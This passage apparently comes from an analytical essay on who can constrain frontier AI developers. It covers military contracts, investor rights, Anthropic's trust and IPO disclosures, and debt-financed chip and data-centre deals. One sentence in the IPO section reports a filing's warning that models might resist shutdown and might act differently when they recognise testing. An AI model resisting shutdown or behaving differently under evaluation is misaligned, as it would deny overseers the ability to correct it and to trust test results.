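The military still could not do without Claude immediately after finding a new supplier. Claude was running on classified networks through Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the war with Iran. According to the same newspaper, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

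The government also wanted Anthropic's next model. In April the company announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose designation of Anthropic under the 2018 act was still in force. Anthropic had given national security customers some of this help for free, so the government was getting the company's latest technology while still trying to punish it. Other developers may reasonably conclude that having a model the government badly wants gives them some protection against threats to cut them off.

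### Should contracts set the rules for military AI?

Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, argues that contracts are a poor way to decide how a government may use AI. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without the public debate that Congress holds over a law. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days, and the public learned of the change from a social media post by Altman.

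Contract limits can also fail when a government can choose between suppliers. If one company forbids the bulk analysis of citizens' records and another allows it, officials can use the stricter company for ordinary work and send the records to the other. Citizens' records are then protected only by the weaker contract.

The remedies for a breach are also weak. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", which falls outside most procurement rules. Under this kind of agreement, the supplier gets only the dispute rights it negotiates. Where a contractor such as Palantir builds the model into its own product, the developer's limits on the model's use may depend on a separate agreement. A developer can try to end the deal, but by then officials may already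 have used its model in the way it objected to.

Even so, the case for letting the buyer choose its terms is strong. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not the head of an AI company. He imagines a future administration that wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. That administration should be free to choose another supplier.

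Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses that a commander who depends on an AI model needs to know that it will perform a lawful task, and that a supplier that reserves control over such tasks creates uncertainty. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, and he backed the administration in the D.C. Circuit case. His concern would justify choosing a different model for critical systems, but it gives less support to restricting what contractors do for other customers.

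Rozenshtein makes the same distinction. He would let Anthropic keep its limits and the Pentagon buy elsewhere, but he opposed the designation and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. He notes that before this dispute, the government had issued only one exclusion order under the 2018 act, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

Tillipman and Rozenshtein both want public law to settle the underlying questions. Rozenshtein argues on practical grounds that Anthropic cannot constrain the government by refusing, because another company will sell it a model without the same limits. A statute, such as the funding bans proposed in Congress, could apply no matter which company supplies the model. It would also make the meaning of "any lawful use" clearer. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance with AI, a contract with that term would no longer permit it.

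Meanwhile, the administration may extend its preferred terms beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, has drafted a similar "any lawful" clause for civilian agencies. The draft would also prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's policies. A developer could respond by training a less restricted version for government customers or by loosening the version it sells to everyone.

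### Using grants to discourage state AI laws

The federal government can also use funding to reduce regulation of AI developers. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump targeted states with AI laws that his administration considers onerous. He told the Commerce Department to deny those states, as far as federal law allows, any money left from their share of a $42.45 billion broadband programme after they have paid to build their networks. He also asked agencies to consider conditions on other grants, such as a promise not to enforce an AI law while the state receives the money.

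Here the government puts pressure on a state, and the developer benefits. A state that badly needs the grant might repeal a safety-testing requirement for AI developers. But Congress created the programme in 2021 to expand internet access. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants to states must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. A state could argue that a rule about testing AI models has little to do with laying cable, and that only Congress could add such a condition.

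## Can investors and lenders impose conditions on a developer?

Investors and lenders supply far more of a frontier developer's money than the Pentagon does, and they can ask for almost anything before they pay. Once they have paid, they have only the rights that their contracts and the law give them. They have six main ways to impose conditions.

| Instrument | What it can block | Who can enforce it |
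|---|---|---|
| Voting shares and board seats | The election of directors, a merger or, through the board, any decision by management | Shareholders with enough votes, or a majority of directors |
| Staged investment | Plans that depend on the next payment | The investor, by not paying |
| Consent rights | Acts named in a contract or charter, such as selling the company | The investor who holds the right, in court if necessary |
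| Loan covenants | Usually more borrowing, sales of assets or payments to shareholders | Lenders, by demanding early repayment |
| Insurance terms | Nothing directly, but a customer or lender may refuse a deal without cover | The insurer, by refusing cover or a claim |
| Disclosures for a public listing | The sale of shares until the disclosures are complete | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or buyers who sue over false statements |

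### How investors and lenders use these rights

A company's board can usually dismiss the chief executive or hold back a product, so the right to choose most of the directors is the strongest on the list. A single seat gives an investor much less power. Before Anthropic went public, investors with preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That director could argue against releasing a model but needed other directors' votes to block the release.

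Consent rights can make a minority's objection count for more. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, some decisions needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, such a decision needed five votes rather than four if the investors' director objected. A secret agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether any concerned safety. loops found no such rule in the charter in force in October 2026, but thought a private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

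Investors normally use consent rights to protect the value of their shares. They could ask for a similar right over large training runs or model releases, although a developer with other offers would have little reason to agree.

Lenders cannot vote, but a broken covenant can give them a great deal of power. Suppose a developer owes one bank $1 billion and other lenders $20 billion, and the larger loans fall due if it defaults on the smaller one. If the developer broke a covenant on the bank's loan, the bank could threaten to make the whole $21 billion fall due. This threat is weaker against a company with plenty of cash. Anthropic, for example, has a $15 billion bank credit line and held almost nine times that in cash and short-term investments in September 2026.

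Covenants can also push a developer to move faster. A lender that requires a minimum level of revenue gives the developer a reason to release its next model on time. A lender could instead reward caution with a lower interest rate, as some loans already do when a company meets an environmental target. But these discounts are typically a few hundredths of a percentage point. If a bank offered Anthropic 0.05 percentage points off a fully drawn $15 billion loan for passing safety audits, the company would save $7.5 million a year, which would be unlikely to make it delay a major model.

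A higher credit rating could weaken lenders' influence further, because lenders usually accept looser covenants from borrowers with higher ratings. The blogger thezvi put Anthropic's bond rating at BB+, one notch below investment grade, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Dario Amodei has said that the company hopes to reach investment grade and borrow more, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

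An insurer could require safety tests before it covers a developer. However, Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not get cover, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An insurer could instead cap its payout, for example at $300 million, but it would then lose the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $30 billion one, so it would have little reason to demand precautions that prevent only the larger accident.

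### OpenAI's disputes with its funders

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and was one of its main early donors. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing creating a for-profit company, he emailed the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the non-profit. OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk had wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and had withheld money during the negotiations. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries and running costs.

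Musk left the board in February 2018. He had sought control over OpenAI's structure or leadership rather than a slower pace, but refusing to pay did not give him that control. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately to compete with Google. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, a much richer funder than Musk.

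By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board could legally keep Altman out, but the company might then have lost almost all its staff.

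TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares pressed OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman after it removed him. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors wanted to decide who ran the company and to protect its business, which in practice favoured speed over caution. An independent review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, so the investors were not clearly overturning a safety decision.

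SoftBank used staged payments to press for a different change. In April 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI capped investors' returns at the time, and the restructuring would give them ordinary shares, making it easier to raise more money. SoftBank's condition therefore pushed OpenAI to move quickly and give investors better financial terms. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

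The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, because they oversee charities and a charity controlled OpenAI. They pressed for caution and continued control by the non-profit. OpenAI had planned to let the commercial company run itself but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talking to them. SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened their position, since a long lawsuit could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

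Under a memorandum with California, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, though it owns only 26% of the shares. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. No investor in these disputes obtained a comparable right to stop a release.

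The committee still has to be willing to use that power. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board and may find it hard to ignore the potential profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop an AI system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A drill watched by outsiders could show whether OpenAI's managers would obey the committee during a profitable launch.

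### When an investor pays in cloud services

An investor that pays partly in computing time gains influence that an ordinary shareholder lacks. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion, of which $2 billion is cash and $8 billion is credit for its own data centres. If the two sides fall out after the developer has used $2 billion of the credit, the developer cannot spend the remaining $6 billion elsewhere. To move to another supplier, it would have to raise another $6 billion and adapt its software.

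The arrangement can also cost the investor less than it appears to. If the cloud company spends $5 billion to supply computing with a list price of $8 billion, its $10 billion investment costs it $7 billion.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had some of these features. During the November 2023 crisis, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment in cash, and that a significant part of it came as cloud computing. This let Microsoft put pressure on the board through OpenAI's future supply of compute, as well as through its staff.

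The FTC's 2025 staff report on cloud partnerships warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, affect rivals' access to computing and engineers, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about their partners. The FTC staff were studying competition and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. But the same features matter for safety, because a cloud company that knows what a developer is training and supplies the machines could notice a dangerous project and threaten to stop it.

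Long contracts can also push a developer to release models quickly. Anthropic agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. Finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* puts the company's total payment commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $71 billion for the twelve months after September 2026. If the payments were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $35.5 billion during a six-month delay to a new model. Existing products would still bring in money, but the company would have a strong reason to release something that could use the computing capacity it was paying for.

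### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust limits investors

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep investors from choosing most of its directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. The trust was meant to supply that accountability. Its design calls for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and can elect and remove four of the seven directors.

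The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to appoint directors willing to do it. They can act only if they hear about a problem in time. loops found that the company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

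An empty board seat can weaken the trust further. In early October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board was evenly split between the trust's appointees and the other directors. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Critics have long doubted that the trust could withstand determined investors. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers describing the original design said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent, which they called a failsafe that protected shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to that power and to a rule letting some groups of shareholders enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published the agreement, so outsiders could not check how large a majority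 was needed.

Anthropic's listing gave the founders much of the power that investors might otherwise have had. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a special share gives the seven co-founders a 50.1% majority, and each of them has one vote on how to use that share. The founders can therefore fill the three board seats that the trust does not control, including the one that preferred investors used to fill. From his reading of the filing, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

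This protects Anthropic equally from an investor who wants a model released early and one who wants it delayed. If fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on. Until then, the trust limits investors mainly with the founders' support. Frazier noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

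### What Anthropic disclosed when it went public

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC on 1 June and published a version on 26 October. The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, a step required before a company can sell shares to the American public. The SEC checks disclosure and does not judge whether a business is safe, so a company can go public with an alarming product if it describes the risks properly.

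The offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and the selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That comes to $93.5 billion. The total is higher than the $81.3 billion reported when trading began because the banks used an option to buy extra shares.

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that models' safety is harder to assess when they recognise that they are being tested. The draft described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* did not include how much the company spends on safety. In September, Anthropic had separately reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in one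 sample week.

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, but it did not commit to slowing down or pausing, and it left the decision to its managers. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

Investors can sue if the registration statement contains a serious falsehood. For example, they might have a case if Anthropic claimed to have completed a safety test that it never ran, but not if a risk it had clearly described came true. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer frank warnings to specific safety promises, which investors could sue over.

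Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest, if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares, so a small charity could qualify. Winning would be much harder, because courts generally accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest unless it is plainly unreasonable. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

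OpenAI had also been due to go public in 2026. Altman said it delayed the offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The company's large losses and a fall in technology shares in November may also have played a part. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reported that OpenAI might list as early as 2027. The delay postpones the prospectus, which would give a detailed public account of OpenAI's finances and governance.

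### Could safety-minded investors restrain a developer?

Some people worried about advanced AI have invested in developers partly hoping to influence them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backed Anthropic in its first funding round in 2021. An early investor could ask for a board seat, or for safety rules that are easier to write before a company has customers and large debts. Profits from the investment could also pay for safety research elsewhere, a large part of Tallinn's reason for investing.

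Tallinn doubts that refusing to invest would have held Anthropic back. He argues that its prominent founders could have raised a similar amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. In his view, they turned to investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He concedes that such backers may have helped them recruit, but he is not sure.

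If Tallinn is right, he also had little power to restrain the company. The founders could have rejected any condition they disliked and taken venture capitalists' money instead, which means r was close to one in the earlier model. He could have secured only conditions the founders already favoured, or disliked less than having venture capitalists as investors. His argument is therefore a better defence of investing for returns than of investing for influence.

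Critics reply that Tallinn considers only his own refusal. If Moskovitz and others in the AI safety community had also refused, Anthropic might have struggled to hire researchers who trusted its intentions, even with plenty of money. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly because a stake might have biased his judgement of the company. Tallinn considers the criticism fair but still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. Neither side can know what would have happened, but it depended on whether researchers as well as investors would have stayed away.

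Investors in a listed company have less leverage over its funding. When a pension fund sells Anthropic shares to another investor, Anthropic loses no money. Such sales hurt the company only if there are enough of them to lower the share price. If the price fell by 10%, Anthropic would have to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same amount. It could also wait to issue more, since it has just sold so many shares.

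Index funds, which buy shares because they belong to a market index, can weaken even that pressure. Khaleej Times reported that the analytics firm Intropic estimated such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of the year. The funds' managers generally cannot sell a company's shares over its safety policy, and although they can vote, the founders can outvote them.

Shareholder votes may achieve little against a controlling founder, as Meta's experience shows. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, but Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes and the company resisted. The activists had identified a real financial risk. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

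*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* argues that developers may have largely freed themselves from their investors. That would weaken their excuse that investors force them to race. Anthropic's founders can outvote every public shareholder, so they cannot justify releasing a model too early by saying that shareholders would have voted them out for waiting.

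## What changes when separate companies borrow to buy a developer's chips and data centres?

A developer can get new chips without selling shares or borrowing if a separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them to the developer. The rent repays the loan. Lenders may accept a plan to rent to a young developer if a richer company, often the chip supplier, promises to cover part of the lenders' losses. Anthropic used this arrangement, called vendor-supported financing, in 2026 to get far more computing power than it could have bought with its own income.

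### Anthropic's chip deal

When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to that plan. About $35 billion was for chips, and the rest was for data centres to house them.

The borrower for the chips is a special purpose vehicle (SPV) created for this deal. It is buying tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google developed with Broadcom, and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, owns the SPV and put in $800 million of equity, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Lenders agreed to provide the other $34.5 billion by buying three classes of notes.

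| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Under its backstop, Broadcom promises to cover losses but doesn't lend the $30 billion itself. If Anthropic stops paying rent, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The A1 and A2 lenders receive the proceeds of a sale first, and Broadcom then pays what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

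The SPV draws the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so its debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. Some investors turned the deal down because this schedule can reduce their returns, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. Those who accepted did not get to see early the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its share sale, but most could rely instead on Broadcom's finances, which were already public.

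### A worked default

Suppose Anthropic stops paying after the SPV has drawn all $34.5 billion but before it has repaid any. For simplicity, this example excludes interest and legal costs.

If the chips resell for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders get all of it, and Broadcom pays them the $18 billion the SPV still owes. The B lenders get nothing. If the chips resell for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders recover their full $30 billion from the sale and Broadcom owes nothing. The B lenders, who lent $4.5 billion, get the remaining $2 billion. Atlas loses its $800 million in both cases, because an owner is paid only after every lender has been repaid.

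The cap on Broadcom's promise matters only if the chips are almost worthless. If nobody would buy them, Broadcom would pay $29 billion and the A1 and A2 lenders would lose $1 billion.

Anthropic would probably have paid some rent before it defaulted. If that rent had cut the A1 and A2 debt to $15 billion, a $12 billion sale would cost Broadcom only $3 billion. Broadcom's risk therefore depends on whether the debt shrinks faster than the chips lose value. The low resale price may also be the more likely one, because Anthropic would be most likely to default after demand for AI computing had collapsed, when other buyers would want fewer chips too. TPUs carry an extra risk because fewer companies can use them than can use Nvidia's chips, as an analyst at the rating agency KBRA pointed out in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

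Lenders have since taken on more of this risk. In October 2026, in a $63 billion deal, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a second company that would buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. This time Broadcom promised to cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. UA.News put Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

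### The data-centre loans

The chips need buildings and electricity, which other companies financed separately. Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a computing company that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

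At Lake Mariner in New York, the data-centre developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% through its project companies. TeraWulf promised to fund the completion of the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent as it receives each one. Google's promise to cover a default by Fluidstack also takes effect only when a lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders if a building isn't finished. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for its promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

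Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. The loans are good evidence that investors will lend against a developer's future revenue when a supplier shares the risk. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the five months to May 2026, and the lenders have not yet been through a downturn. They might not lend to a developer whose sales had stalled.

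### How Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI used similar deals

Meta is rich enough to provide its own guarantee. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana expected to cost about $27 billion. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta's leases initially run for only four years, though it can extend them. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much value, it must pay the venture, up to a cap. This protects the venture's lenders against much of the loss. 董 reports that the venture's bonds, known as Beignet bonds, therefore traded at about the level of Meta's own debt.

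In January 2026, Apollo announced that its funds were leading a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle that was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, to lease to a subsidiary of Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. Nvidia also invested in the vehicle. SpaceX took on the leasing arrangement when it acquired xAI in February. An equity investor can lose no more than it puts in, whereas Broadcom could lose billions by guaranteeing an SPV in which it has invested nothing.

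Nvidia took on a much larger risk for the Ohio campus that SB Energy will lease to OpenAI, guaranteeing up to $105 billion in connection with the leases. *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the terms in Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy can seek another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia generally pays the difference if the proceeds fall short of a guaranteed minimum value. For example, if the minimum for one building were $20 billion and SB Energy recovered $14 billion, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia, but may be unable to if it is insolvent.

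CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* called this a guarantee of lease payments, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stressed that it covers the value of the data centres. Dina's description is closer to the terms, although a missed payment by OpenAI can trigger the guarantee. It doesn't pay for the chips inside the data centres, which only Nvidia will supply.

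In July, *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) reported that the two companies were discussing a larger guarantee, of $250 billion. The final deal covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8, which may explain part of the reduction. Nvidia can choose whether to support the remaining capacity.

| Assets | User | Owner | Who shares the losses if the user leaves |
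|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | Anthropic | SPV owned by Atlas | Broadcom, through a backstop |
| Hyperion campus | Meta | Venture owned 80% by Blue Owl funds | Meta, through a guarantee of the campus's value |
| Nvidia chips and other equipment | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Valor's vehicle | Nvidia, through its investment |
| Ohio campus | OpenAI | SB Energy | Nvidia, through a guarantee of the leases' value |

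### When do the debts appear in a developer's accounts?

Accountants have to decide whether the developer controls the company that borrowed, and whether the developer's lease has begun.

If the developer controls an SPV, the developer must consolidate it, which means adding the SPV's assets and debts to its own accounts. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it kept debts out of its accounts by using partnerships with outside investors. American rule-makers responded by extending consolidation beyond companies in which a business owns most of the votes. A business must now also consolidate a thinly funded SPV, known as a variable interest entity, if it directs the activities that most affect the SPV's financial performance and stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant.

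capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, describes Anthropic's chip SPV as this kind of entity. Atlas's equity makes up only about 2% of its funding, so share ownership is a poor guide to who controls it. Accountants would have to look at who manages the leases, who could sell the chips after a default and who would bear the loss. Anthropic does not have to consolidate the SPV merely because it uses the chips. Broadcom has to consider the same test, since it has rights over the chips after a default and could lose billions.

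Meta concluded that it did not have to consolidate the Hyperion venture because it did not direct the activities that mattered most. Critics can reasonably object that Meta chose the site and will use the whole campus. Whether Meta must consolidate the venture depends on who has the power to make its main decisions, which is a matter of judgement.

Even if a developer doesn't consolidate the SPV, it must record a liability for its own lease when the owner hands over the chips or building. The liability is the present value of the rent the developer has promised to pay, so a longer lease at the same annual rent adds more. Extensions count only if the developer is reasonably certain to use them. At a 5% interest rate, a four-year lease with rent of $2 billion paid at the end of each year adds about $7 billion to the developer's liabilities. If the developer is reasonably certain to extend it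 to 20 years, the lease adds about $25 billion. If the developer also guarantees the building's value when it leaves, it adds only the amount it will probably have to pay under the guarantee.

Guarantors such as Broadcom normally disclose the most they might have to pay, but record a much smaller liability on their balance sheets, based on the guarantee's estimated value. Someone who reads only the balance sheet could therefore miss most of the possible loss.

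Rating agencies try to correct for these differences. S&P and Moody's generally count recorded lease liabilities as debt, and their analysts can also count a guarantee as debt or assume that a company will renew a short lease. S&P rated the Hyperion bonds only one step below Meta, which suggests that it put great weight on Meta's promises. Recorded liabilities exclude leases that have not begun. Anthropic had signed $321 billion of these by June 2026, so an analyst who left them out would have missed most of the company's future rent.

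Outsiders struggled to work out Anthropic's total commitments. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. When Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October, it blacked out the total, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A week later Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion. By 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* noted another $150–175 billion of commitments without fixed dollar amounts.

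Some of these totals cover different periods or include optional spending, so they don't show that anyone concealed debt. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing. But the public got a single official figure only because Anthropic was selling shares. A developer that stays private can sign similar contracts without publishing the total.

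### Who gains the power to refuse?

When a developer has to buy its own chips, its cash and credit limit how many it can get. Leasing from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) weakens that limit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, more than twice its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. An investor who hoped to slow Anthropic by refusing to buy its shares would also have to consider whether insurers and banks would keep lending to the companies Anthropic leases from.

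These lenders and guarantors can refuse too. Broadcom was in a strong position in the first chip deal because its promise covered 87% of the debt. The A2 lenders accepted an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders did, or $660 million a year less on $24 billion, which gives some idea of what Broadcom's refusal would have cost. Epoch AI treats that gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise to the A2 lenders, because they are also repaid before the B lenders.

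That gap helps estimate c, the extra cost of replacement money in the earlier model, but is little help in estimating r, the share Anthropic could have replaced. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backstop, but they might not have lent another $30 billion at any rate Anthropic would accept. Broadcom's refusal would have made the chips more expensive if investors had lent the money anyway, but otherwise it could have kept most of the chips out of Anthropic's hands.

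A refusal is most effective before the parties sign. After that, lenders usually have to keep lending if the borrower meets the agreed conditions, and the owner of leased chips generally can't take them back while the tenant pays its rent and follows the contract. A guarantor that wanted safety tests would need to write them into the deal at the start, perhaps as a condition of each new delivery, and loan covenants could contain similar terms. Adding such terms later would be difficult, especially since the original lenders had sold about half of the chip SPV's debt to other investors by June, according to 董.

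Anthropic's agreement to rent computing from SpaceX gives the supplier more continuing control. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3–5 billion. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through xAI, so it might end the contract for reasons unrelated to safety.

Nvidia can still choose whether to back the remaining capacity in Ohio, so it could ask OpenAI for a safety commitment first. But it would risk losing a very large order for its chips. Its influence over the capacity it has already backed could end early, because those guarantees can expire once OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

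Suppliers provide these guarantees to sell more equipment, so the conditions they attach are more likely to reward growth than caution. Under a separate $125.2 billion lease, Broadcom agreed to let Anthropic pay about a third of the rent, up to $42 billion, with convertible notes instead of cash (TradingPedia, *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic*, 2026). Interest on the notes is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises from 9% to 13%. With $10 billion of notes outstanding, the higher rate would add $400 million in interest in the first year. A safety delay that reduced revenue could trigger the increase.

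Broadcom's finances limit how much it can guarantee. Broadcom (2026) announced that the first chip deal would begin a programme of more than 20 gigawatts for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, this would cost roughly $700 billion. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt in May. Broadcom could owe at most about $72 billion on Anthropic's two chip deals, and only if both failed at their peak and the equipment was nearly worthless.

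The guarantees could also make a developer's failure more damaging. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, told Fortune that they may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. If Broadcom stopped offering backstops after one developer defaulted, other developers could all lose access to cheap loans at once. A government worried about that might rescue the first developer, which would weaken any funder's threat to let it run out of money.

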